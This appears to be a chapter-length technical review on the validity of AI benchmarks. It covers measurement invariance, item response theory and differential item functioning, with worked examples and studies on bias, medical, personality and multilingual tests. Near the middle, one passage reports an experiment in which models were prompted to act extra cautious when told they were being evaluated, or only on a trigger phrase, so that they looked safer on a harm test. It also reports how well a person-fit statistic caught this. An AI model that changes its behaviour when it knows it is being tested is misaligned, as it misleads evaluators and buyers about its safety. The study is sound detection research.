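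BBQ is a test of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The weak correlation with other bias benchmarks is limited evidence against BBQ, since those benchmarks also disagree with one another. The correlation with reasoning benchmarks is stronger evidence that BBQ accuracy partly depends on reasoning ability.

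BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. An employer who uses a model to screen job applications might see the score rise from one release to the next because the new model has better reading comprehension, with no change in how it treats women who apply.

### Checking an exam against patient records

Correlations among benchmarks can't show whether any of them predicts performance outside benchmarks. Alaa and colleagues tested whether MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam, does so. For each question, they found ten cases in a large hospital's records where the physician's assessment and plan contained the correct answer, a drug or diagnosis. They then compared models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the real cases, which had no answer options.

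| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if right on the matching question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between accuracy on the exam and accuracy on real cases as modest, but across these seven models it is about −0.06, or practically zero. Llama 3 came second from last on the exam but first on the real cases. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and GPT-4 scored lower on the real notes because it often gave no answer. The models are also old by now, but a hospital that had chosen among them by exam score would have chosen badly.

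The last column is more encouraging than the paper suggests. Alaa and colleagues conclude that getting a question right does little to predict success on similar patients, because the figures in that column are only slightly above overall accuracy on real cases. But the better comparison is with questions the model got wrong. PMY MedLlama's 36% must be an average of its success after right answers and after wrong ones:

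$$0.36 = 0.75 \times 0.45 + 0.25 \times x,$$

which gives an $x$ of about 0.09. So it succeeded on 45% of real cases when it had answered the matching question correctly and on roughly 9% when it had not. The same sum gives a gap of more than 25 points for four of the seven models, though only about 3 points for GPT-4. (It assumes that both accuracy figures cover the same questions.) MedQA told the hospital almost nothing about which model to choose, yet for several models it was informative about which diagnoses and drugs they would get wrong.

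### When the order of models survives

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks are mostly discussing different uses of them. Researchers want a compass, which shows whether a new model is better than the old one, while regulators want a certificate that the model is good enough. ImageNet worked as a compass when researchers rebuilt its test set in 2019, because the models kept their order even though their accuracy fell. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the same result on two later image datasets, LAIONet and ImageNot.

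This is a good defence of how researchers use benchmarks, and Koyejo is careful about its limits. The ImageNet result came from testing image classifiers on new images for the same task. It shows that model rankings can hold, but not that they always will. Rankings can change when some developers train their models more heavily for a test than others do. They also changed between MedQA and the hospital's records, where the task was different.

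Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough for a particular deployment. A perfect ranking of the seven medical models on real cases would have put Llama 3 first, even though it was wrong more often than right. Weather forecasting has a similar problem. GraphCast, a machine-learning system, beat the leading conventional forecast on several measures in the benchmark WeatherBench. But Freiesleben and Zezulka note that its longer-range forecasts are often too smooth, and that standard measures tend to penalise errors about storms too lightly. An energy company planning for high winds needs accurate storm forecasts.

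High agreement between two rankings can also hide a reversal at the top, where most buyers choose. If two tests rank 20 models identically except that the top two change places, the rank correlation is still 0.998.

A misleading benchmark also harms different people depending on who uses it. A researcher who follows one wastes a training run, while a clinic puts patients at risk who had no say in the decision. The clinic can protect them by using public rankings only to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models on its own past cases. Koyejo points out that a regulator can't rely on a private trial in the same way. It may have to decide before the system is in use, on public evidence, while developers optimise for whatever test it chooses.

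## Testing whether a score means the same thing across groups

When two groups of test-takers score differently, they may differ in ability, or the test may work differently for each group. Psychologists have faced this problem for decades when comparing people of different sexes, countries and first languages. In AI evaluation, the groups might be models from different developers, or the same models answering in English and in Swahili. Two equally skilled models from different developers can score differently, for example, because developers optimise for public tests to different degrees.

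### Measurement invariance and its four levels

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that test-takers with equal latent ability have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. *Latent ability* is the unobserved level of a construct, which researchers estimate from a test-taker's pattern of responses. The standard definition goes back to Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*:

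$$F(x \mid \theta, g) = F(x \mid \theta),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores $x$, $\theta$ is ability and $g$ is the group. Groups can still differ in average ability, and so in average score. But for anyone who already knows a test-taker's ability, learning the group should not change the expected score.

Nobody can observe $\theta$, so researchers test the condition through a model that links it to scores. For item $i$ in group $g$, the usual factor model is

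$$X_i = \alpha_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\theta + \varepsilon_{ig}.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the expected score at $\theta = 0$, the loading $\lambda$ is the rise in score for each unit of ability, and $\varepsilon$ is a residual. Suppose a judge model grades medical replies out of 100 and gives wordy replies 5 extra points whatever their quality. If all of one developer's models are wordy, $\alpha$ is 5 points higher for that developer, and its models outscore equally skilled rivals by that amount. Suppose also that the judge is half as sensitive to quality in Swahili as in English, so $\lambda$ is 5 instead of 10. A model with $\theta = 2$ then loses 10 points by answering in Swahili, and a model with $\theta = -2$ gains 10.

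Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | Equal across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong to which factor | whether the construct has the same broad structure |
| Metric | loadings as well | how strongly the construct relates to other things, such as model size |
| Scalar | intercepts as well | the groups' average abilities |
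| Strict | residual variances as well | observed scores, including their scatter around ability |

*Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) explains the levels in terms of regression. Each group has a line relating an item's score to the factor. At the metric level the lines are parallel, at the scalar level they coincide, and at the strict level the points in each group also scatter equally widely around the shared line. To find out which level holds, a researcher fits the model with all its parameters free to differ between groups, then adds the constraints one level at a time until the fit becomes clearly worse.

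Evaluators mostly compare average scores, which requires the scalar level of invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires this level before interpreting any difference between groups' scores. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions needs strict invariance, and an example with a cut-off shows why. Suppose a clinic accepts any model that scores above 70, and two models both have a true level of 60. If scores scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 5 in the first model's group and 10 in the second's, the first model has a 2% chance of being accepted and the second has a 16% chance.

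### Equal measurement and equal prediction

The clinic wants to use the score to predict how a model will do on its own patients. A test that measures two groups equally well generally doesn't predict equally well for both. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved two theorems in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) that give conditions under which prediction formulas differ between groups even though the factor model is the same in both.

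A simple case is enough to see the conflict. Let the test score be $X = \theta + \varepsilon$ and the later performance be $Y = \theta + \delta$, with the same error variances in both groups and the same spread of ability. The best prediction for a member of group $g$ who scores $x$ is then

$$E(Y \mid x, g) = \rho x + (1-\rho)\mu_g,$$

where $\rho$ is the test's reliability and $\mu_g$ is the group's mean ability. Suppose large developers' models average 60, small developers' models average 40, and $\rho$ is 0.8. A score of 50 predicts a performance of 52 for a large developer's model and 48 for a small developer's. The test has treated both models identically. But a 50 from a group that averages 60 is more likely to be a good model that had bad luck, and a 50 from a group that averages 40 is more likely to be a weaker model that had good luck. In this simple case, the two predictions agree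 only if the groups have the same mean or the test has no error.

The same thing happens with pass marks. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008), Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts considered an invariant test of one ability and two groups that differ in their mean but not their spread. Truly qualified members of the higher group are more likely to pass than truly qualified members of the lower group. Unqualified members of the lower group are more likely to fail. (Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, later corrected and generalised these results.)

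If a benchmark predicts performance in use differently for two developers' models, that doesn't by itself prove the benchmark is biased, nor does equal prediction rule out bias. When equal scores predict different performance for different groups of job applicants, an employer has to choose between treating equal scores equally and making the best forecast for each person. A clinic choosing software has an easier decision because it can consider a developer's record with little moral concern.

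Estimating abilities can reintroduce the problem. Many programs pull each estimate towards an average, because a very high or low score is probably partly due to luck. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* proves that such estimates are generally not invariant, even when every item is. In the example above, a program that pulled estimates towards each group's own mean would give different estimated abilities to two models from different groups that both scored 50.

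### Personality tests made for people

Personality tests are the clearest example of invariance failing in AI. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 two questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion.

The first questionnaire had 50 items, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Questionnaires like this pair items such as "I am extraverted" with opposites such as "I am introverted". After the researcher reverses the scores on the second kind, both kinds should give about the same average. The difference between the two averages is the *agree bias*. It was close to zero for people on average, while someone who strongly agreed with everything would get 4 on the five-point scale. GPT-4 got 0.6, which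 was higher than 89% of people and therefore unusual, but well within the human range. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5, which almost no human respondent reached (p < 0.005). A model with a large agree bias will look extraverted or introverted depending on which kind of item the test mostly contains.

For the second questionnaire, the BFI-2, each model answered as 100 different fictional people. Human answers to its 60 items fall into five clean clusters, one for each trait, but none of the models' answers did. Sühr and colleagues then checked how well the factor structure that psychologists use for people fitted the models' answers, using an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum. With three sub-traits for each trait, the index was 0.90 for people and between 0.39 and 0.61 for the models. On this index, GPT-4 did clearly worse than people only when the sub-traits were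 included. Without them, it scored 0.78 and people scored 0.79, both below the minimum.

Those answers failed at the configural level, so there was no point in testing whether loadings or intercepts were equal. Yet GPT-4's answers were more internally consistent (at least 0.90) than people's (0.87). Someone who looked only at internal consistency would have concluded that the questionnaire worked very well.

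The fictional people make these results harder to interpret. Psychologists study how traits vary across a population, and it isn't obvious whether a language model is one individual or a whole population. The study needed the fictional people because the models' answers otherwise varied too little for a factor analysis, but this meant it measured how the models play characters. More recent models seem better at playing characters. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models imitating real people often reached configural invariance with human answers, sometimes after the researchers removed a few items, though some failed at the metric level.

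*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) dismisses such tests as "trivial and irrelevant" because human populations often fail them too. Those failures are a good reason not to treat the 0.95 threshold as absolute, but they don't explain the large gap between people and models on the same structure. When two human populations fail, researchers are usually careful about comparing them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work that found other problems, including that models refused to answer nearly 30% of the time on standard human scales and that translating an item changed scores by 5% to 20%.

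Invariance can also fail between two language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions. Ten more points on law therefore raise a model's overall score by about 1.3 points, while ten more on chemistry raise it by about 0.2. Fine-tuning a model on legal texts will improve its MMLU score, but it would be strange to conclude that the model has gained general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues still accept MMLU as a way to rank models on that dataset.

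### Item response theory

Factor models suit graded scores, but most benchmark items are simply right or wrong. *Item response theory* (IRT) covers these with statistical models that give the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's latent ability and the item's properties. In the one-parameter or *Rasch* model, the only such property is the item's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

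A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Each extra unit of ability, called a *logit*, multiplies the odds of passing by $e$, or about 2.7, so a test-taker one logit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

The two-parameter model adds the item's *discrimination* $a$, which controls how steeply the chance rises with ability:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

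With $a = 2$, the test-taker one logit above the difficulty has an 88% chance. The three-parameter model adds a floor $c$, because even a very weak test-taker can get a multiple-choice item right by luck:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With four options and $c = 0.25$, the chance of a correct answer at $\theta = b$ is 62.5%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that $c$ is often lower in practice than the random-guessing rate.

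All three models assume *local independence*, which means that once a test-taker's ability is known, whether they pass one item doesn't help predict whether they will pass another. MGSM breaks this assumption because it repeats the same problems in several languages.

The data can help choose between the item response models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted them to answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Items differed roughly tenfold in discrimination within every benchmark, so the one-parameter model was too simple. Adding the floor parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark by one standard criterion, and on none by a stricter one.

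### Differential item functioning

In IRT, measurement invariance means each item has the same parameters in every group. An item violates this, and shows *differential item functioning* (DIF), when equally able test-takers from different groups pass it at different rates.

A gap in pass rates is not enough to show DIF. Suppose strong test-takers pass an item 90% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time, in both groups. If three-quarters of one group are strong and only one-quarter of the other, the pass rates are 80% and 60%. The whole gap comes from ability, and the item has no DIF. (An audit of a safety benchmark, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), likewise separates the question of whether an item behaves the same way for two developers' models from the question of whose models are safer.)

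School tests offer a typical case of real DIF. Liu and Bradley (2021), in *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, compared American students' answers to 76 mathematics items from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Of these students, 4,196 spoke English at home and 670 spoke another language. Three methods of detecting DIF flagged the same 10 items, all of which favoured the students who spoke English at home.

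DIF can also change with ability. Psychologists call this *non-uniform* DIF, as opposed to *uniform* DIF, which puts the same group at a disadvantage at every level of ability. *Psychometric properties of the Children's Response Styles Questionnaire*, a study of children in Hong Kong, found that the item "When I am sad, I think about how alone I feel" separated girls with high and low levels of the trait more sharply than it separated boys, although its difficulty was about the same for both sexes.

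### How to look for it

To test for differential item functioning (DIF), the analyst compares a *focal* group, such as one developer's models, with a *reference* group, such as all other developers' models. The analyst first chooses *anchor items*, assumes they are free of DIF, and uses them to put both groups on the same ability scale. Analysts often start by treating the whole test as the anchor.

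The analyst next matches test-takers on ability, most simply by sorting them into bands by total score. Liu and Bradley used five bands. The analyst then compares the two groups' pass rates on one item within each band.

The *Mantel-Haenszel* procedure, which Liu and Bradley describe as the most widely used, combines the bands into a single odds ratio. It is quick and doesn't require an IRT model, but it can miss non-uniform DIF, because a disadvantage in the low band may cancel an advantage in the high band. Logistic regression avoids this by estimating

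$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG,$$

where $S$ is the matching score and $G$ is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. A nonzero $\beta_2$ with no $\beta_3$ indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero $\beta_3$ means that the gap varies with ability.

An IRT-based test fits a model to the data twice. The first fit forces the item to have the same parameters in both groups, and the second lets them differ. If the second fit is better by more than chance would explain, the item has DIF. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* used this method to check a depression questionnaire for differences between men and women with diabetes. The method lets the analyst see whether the difficulty or the discrimination differs between the groups, but it needs enough data to estimate both.

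After the first round, the analyst *purifies* the matching score by removing the flagged items, then repeats the comparison, because items with DIF distort the score used to match the groups. In the iterative version, the analyst repeats this until two rounds in a row flag the same items. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, recommend some form of purification because earlier comparisons found that it helped detect more of the items with real DIF, especially when many items had it.

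Finally, the analyst has to allow for the number of items tested. At the usual 5% significance level, a 76-item test with no DIF would produce about four false flags. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of items, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags may be false, but that a stricter threshold also misses items with real DIF.

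### A worked example

Suppose 40 models in the reference group and 40 in the focal group take a test. After matching, each group has 20 models in a low-ability band and 20 in a high-ability band. On one item, the results are:

| Band | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Focal: pass | Focal: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

Call the four counts in band $k$, from left to right, $A_k$, $B_k$, $C_k$ and $D_k$, and let $T_k$ be their total, here 40. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

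$$OR = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / T_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / T_k} = \frac{3.50 + 2.25}{1.50 + 0.75} \approx 2.56.$$

The odds of passing are about two and a half times as high for a reference model as for an equally able focal model. The logarithm of this ratio is 0.94, so if the Rasch model holds, the item is 0.94 logits harder for the focal group.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test maker, converts the ratio to a scale called *delta*:

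$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln(2.56) \approx -2.2.$$

Negative values mean the item favours the reference group. An absolute value below 1 counts as negligible and 1.5 or more counts as large, so this effect is large.

To see whether chance could explain it, we compare the 28 passes in the reference group with the number to expect if the groups had equal odds. In the low band, 16 of 40 models passed, so we would expect 8 of the 20 reference models to pass. In the high band we would expect 16.5. The test statistic is

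$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(|28 - 24.5| - 0.5\right)^2}{2.46 + 1.48} \approx 2.3,$$

where the denominator adds the variances of $A_k$ in the two bands and the 0.5 is a correction for small counts. The p-value is about 0.13, which is not significant even before any correction for the other items.

The ETS label for this item depends on the version of the rules. Liu and Bradley describe a version based on size alone, which would put the item in class C, for large DIF. The version in Henninger and colleagues also requires statistical significance, which the item lacks, so it falls in class A, for negligible DIF. "Negligible" is misleading here because the 95% interval for the item's odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 7.3, so the data are compatible with both no DIF and very large DIF.

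With 200 models in each group and the same pass rates, $\chi^2$ would be about 15, the p-value about 0.0001, and the item would be in class C under both versions. *Beyond the Score*, which describes how the American Board of Emergency Medicine checks its exams, gives 200 per group as the recommended minimum. Few AI evaluations have close to that many models per group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' pool of 192 models, very large for this field, included 36 from Alibaba and 3 from Amazon.

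In large samples, by contrast, even trivial differential item functioning (DIF) becomes statistically significant. Henninger and colleagues simulated a small-to-medium difference of 0.4 logits. A method that relies on significance detected it between 18% and 98% of the time, depending on the sample size. Analysts therefore need to look at both the size of the effect and its uncertainty.

### Why the choice of anchors is circular

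To find which items are free of DIF, the analyst must match the groups on ability, which itself requires items that are free of DIF. The Rasch model depends only on $\theta - b$, so if every item is one logit harder for the focal group, the data will look exactly as they would if that group were one logit less able. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* makes the general point that analysts can't separate the two explanations without a further assumption, such as a set of items known to have no DIF.

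Suppose five items in a ten-item test are one logit harder for the focal group. An analyst who uses the other five as anchors will find that the groups are equally able and that the first five items are biased against the focal group. An analyst who anchors on the first five will find that the focal group is less able and that the other five items are biased in its favour. The two accounts fit the data equally well.

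Purification usually resolves this by assuming that a reasonably large set of items has no DIF. That is plausible for a school exam that experts have already reviewed. But if a developer has trained its models on most of a benchmark, purification could keep the leaked items as anchors and flag the clean ones as unfair to that developer. Newly written items, which no model could have seen in training, would be safer anchors.

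The total score may also hide the problem. *Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter, notes that items with DIF in opposite directions can cancel out over a whole test. Two developers' models might then have comparable totals even though half the items favour one and half favour the other.

### When a second ability looks like bias

Meredith argued that bias probably comes from other latent variables that are irrelevant to the test's purpose. In the PISA example, that variable could well be reading ability. A long word problem requires a student to read English as well as do mathematics, so two students with equal mathematical ability may have different chances of answering it correctly.

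Whether a DIF flag indicates bias depends on what the test is meant to measure. The need to read English is a nuisance in a test of arithmetic, but it may belong in a test of how well a student will do in an American classroom. AI evaluators face the same choice. One developer's models might do better on coding items with very long files because they handle long inputs better. To a company with a huge codebase, that is part of being good at coding, while a teacher looking for help with short exercises may consider it irrelevant. The DIF statistic would be the same in both cases, so evaluators have to decide what the test should measure before they can treat a flag as evidence of bias.

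### Pools of related models

The Mantel-Haenszel test treats the test-takers as independent, but models often share training data or are versions of one another. Sühr and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard were based on very few pre-trained models.

Suppose the focal group's 20 models are ten versions each of two base models, and that versions of the same base have a correlation of 0.5 in their results on an item. By the usual formula for clustered samples, they carry about as much information as

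$$\frac{20}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 3.6$$

independent models. A p-value that assumes 20 will be much too small. The analyst could keep one version of each base model, but that would make a small pool even smaller.

### IRT with few models

The precision of an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depends mainly on how many test-takers have answered it. School exams usually have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items, but AI benchmarks tend to have only a few dozen models, and having thousands of items doesn't make up for that.

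With a small pool of models, a single item can easily make the estimation fail. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well discrimination estimates hold up by splitting their pool in half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and estimated them again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that penalise extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An analyst who picked the "most informative" items from an uncorrected fit would mostly be picking items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

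The fifteen language models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) were too few to fit a two-parameter item response model. The fit failed to converge even with a penalty on discrimination, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to +11.1 logits. With a gap of 27 logits, the best and worst language models' odds of passing any item of average discrimination would differ enormously. According to the paper, the usual recommendation for a two-parameter model is at least 200 test-takers.

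Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic check so far in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, and tried to recover the true values with four common estimation tools. Classical tools sometimes could not handle very large benchmarks. Faster tools could, but they gave unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Benchmarks often have such pools of models, since a few strong commercial models may be far more capable than the many small open ones. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well, and recommended that researchers simulate data from their own fitted model to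 check whether their method recovers the values they put in.

Simpler statistical models need less data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used only the one-parameter model, ran each AI model on each item several times, and got very similar difficulties and abilities from different variants of the analysis. This consistency suggests that the estimation is sound, but it doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a different kind of AI model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) instead gets more information from each answer by using both the probability the AI model gives the correct option and whether it chose that option.

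Evaluators have nevertheless begun to look for DIF in capability tests across languages and in safety tests across developers. With pools this small, a study that finds no DIF often could not have detected it.

### From a group to one test-taker

A buyer couldn't conclude that a particular model's score is valid even if an evaluator somehow had thousands of independent models and showed that the benchmark was strictly invariant across developers.

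The benchmark could measure the wrong thing equally in every group. If all developers trained their models on the same leaked questions to the same degree, the benchmark would measure memorization in every group and still pass every invariance test.

The groups the evaluator compared might also be the wrong ones. A test can be invariant across developers but not across languages, or not between models that reason at length and models that answer immediately. *Rasch trees*, which Henninger and colleagues set out to improve, search a dataset for groups with different item difficulties. On nine science questions from a German quiz, a tree found two groups among 500 people and seven among 5,000. The larger sample revealed finer divisions by age, occupation and student status, some perhaps too small to matter. But a tree can only divide test-takers by recorded characteristics, and it can't identify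 a single test-taker for whom the item difficulties differ.

Even with the right construct and the right groups, each score contains error. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 Rasch items, the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.2 logits. On a new item whose difficulty equals that estimate, the model's true chance of passing could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

*Person-fit statistics* address part of this problem by checking whether one test-taker's pattern of answers makes sense. The best-known, $l_z$, starts from the log-likelihood of the test-taker's answers,

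$$l = \sum_j \left[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right],$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $P_j$ is the chance of passing item $j$ at the estimated ability. Subtracting the expected value of $l$ and dividing by its standard deviation gives

$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{SD(l)}.$$

A large negative value means that the pattern is very unlikely for someone of that ability.

Suppose a test has five easy items, which a given test-taker should pass 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which it should pass 10% of the time. Model E passes all the easy items and none of the hard ones. Model F passes three easy items and two hard ones. Both score 5 out of 10 and get the same estimated ability, but the person-fit statistic $l_z$ is about +1.1 for Model E and −3.2 for Model F. Model F may have memorised the answers to two hard items or misread some easy questions. Either way, its score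 is a poor guide to which new items it will pass.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested $l_z$ on language models. They told a model in its prompt that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made it look safer on a test of harmful requests than it normally was. In some runs the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, $l_z$ flagged 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. But it flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item, because a uniformly cautious model gives the same pattern of answers as a model that is genuinely safer. Comparing the model's new ability estimate with an older one caught 84% of those runs, but that requires an earlier test on which the model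 behaved normally.

The 10% false-alarm rate also limits what a flag can show about a single model. If 5 models in 100 were selectively cautious and the statistic detected 90% of them, it would flag four or five of them and nine or ten honest models, so about two flags in three would be false. A flag is therefore good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely, but much too weak to justify accusing a developer of cheating. The experiment also used prompts rather than training, so it doesn't show whether $l_z$ would detect a model trained to keep its pattern of answers plausible.

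## Capability benchmarks across languages, prompts and model families

Four studies from 2026 apply differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, or similar methods, to capability tests. They compare results across languages, model families and prompts, and between chatbots and human students.

### The same questions in other languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether items are as hard in translation as in English. About 100 open models answered MGSM's 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages and 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven. The study fitted a separate Rasch model to each language. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, and each remaining item's difficulty was compared with its difficulty in English.

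On average across the other languages, 48.3% of the tested MGSM problems and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU questions shifted significantly. Much of the Global MMLU average comes from Swahili, in which 69% of the questions shifted, compared with an average of 24% in the other five languages. Both averages exclude the anchors, which are the most stable items. If none of the anchors shifted, the 48.3% of the 187 tested MGSM problems would be 36% of the whole benchmark.

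The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. What that does to a model's chance of passing depends on how high the chance was in English:

| Chance in English | 1.14 logits harder | 1.50 logits harder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 18% |
| 75% | 49% | 40% |
| 90% | 74% | 67% |
| 99% | 97% | 96% |

If an item instead becomes easier, a 50% chance of a correct answer rises to 76% or 82%. Among items with significant DIF, Dhar and colleagues put the average change at about 38 percentage points for a model that starts at 50%. These averages are slightly inflated because they ignore the direction of each shift, so random errors can't cancel. With 102 models, an item whose difficulty hadn't changed would still typically appear to shift by 0.2 logits or more.

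As in any anchored comparison, a change that made every problem equally harder in Telugu would appear as lower ability rather than differential item functioning (DIF). The percentages therefore measure how unevenly translation affects the items. Models could still do badly in a language with little DIF.

It is unclear which subjects translate best. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable, because their order of difficulty was more consistent across languages. But science, technology and mathematics also had the highest rate of differential item functioning (45.1%, against 23.5% for the humanities). Both results could be right if science questions range so widely from easy to hard that even a large shift in difficulty rarely changes their order.

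Model rankings were more consistent across languages than item estimates were. The researchers selected half of the items using difficulties estimated in one language, then used those items to rank models in another. For models not used to select the items, the median correlation with the full-test ranking was 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on Global MMLU. Selecting items by discrimination as well lowered the Global MMLU correlation to 0.777, because an item's discrimination in one language correlated only weakly with its discrimination in another (about 0.10).

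The MGSM result is weak evidence that difficulty carries over between languages, because a random half of the problems reaches about 0.96. Almost any 125 of these problems will rank the models in much the same order. Choosing by difficulty does help on Global MMLU, where a random half reaches only about 0.70. Both comparisons are between a short test and the full test in the same language, so they don't show whether the best model in English is also the best in Swahili, which a Swahili speaker choosing a model would want to know.

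### Mistranslated questions and misread answers

Some of the differences in scores between languages come from translation mistakes. When Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran MGSM in the usual way for *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. They then looked at the questions that models failed. One German translation left out the "not" in a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts. In another, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon had become five times cheaper.

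The grading program also misread correct answers. French answers often had a dot where English has a comma, so the program read 2.000 (two thousand) as 2. Allowing for this raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250.

The repair method may have made the gap between languages look smaller than it is. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models failed, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. This could also remove questions that models had failed because they were weak in the language. Smaller models still had large gaps after the repairs. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters,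 so their results probably reflect both real weakness in some languages and faulty questions.

Translation can also make an item too easy. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) found systematic errors in Global MMLU and another translation of MMLU, caused by translating each question separately from its answer options. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to, translating this way can leave a grammatical gender ending that gives away the answer.

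### Near-ties between model families

Open models come in families such as Llama and Qwen, whose members mostly derive from one developer's models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) asked whether close comparisons between families depend on which items a benchmark includes. They took existing answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks and sorted the models into five families by name.

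For item $i$ and a model $m$ from family $f$, their statistical model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{im}}{1-P_{im}} = \eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{if},$$

where $\eta_{im}$ is the contribution of the model's abilities, $b_i$ is how easy the item is in general, and $\delta_{if}$ is any advantage the family has left on that item. An item's DIF is the difference between the largest and smallest $\delta$. The ability term combines between 8 and 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark, and the researchers estimated it without using the family labels.

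They then split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. Using the first half, they picked the 50% of items with the least DIF within each subject and difficulty level. They scored models from the second half on those items, then swapped the halves, so no model was scored on items picked using its own results. They weighted the scores so that each subject and difficulty level kept its original share of the total.

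Overall rankings barely changed when only the low-DIF items were used. They correlated at 0.900 to 0.948 with the rankings on the full benchmarks, and 2.5% to 4.2% of model pairs from different families changed order. Pairs within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmarks changed order much more often.

But any test cut to half its length will reorder some close pairs. For comparison, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random sets of items for each benchmark, with the same length and the same mix of subjects and difficulties as the low-DIF set:

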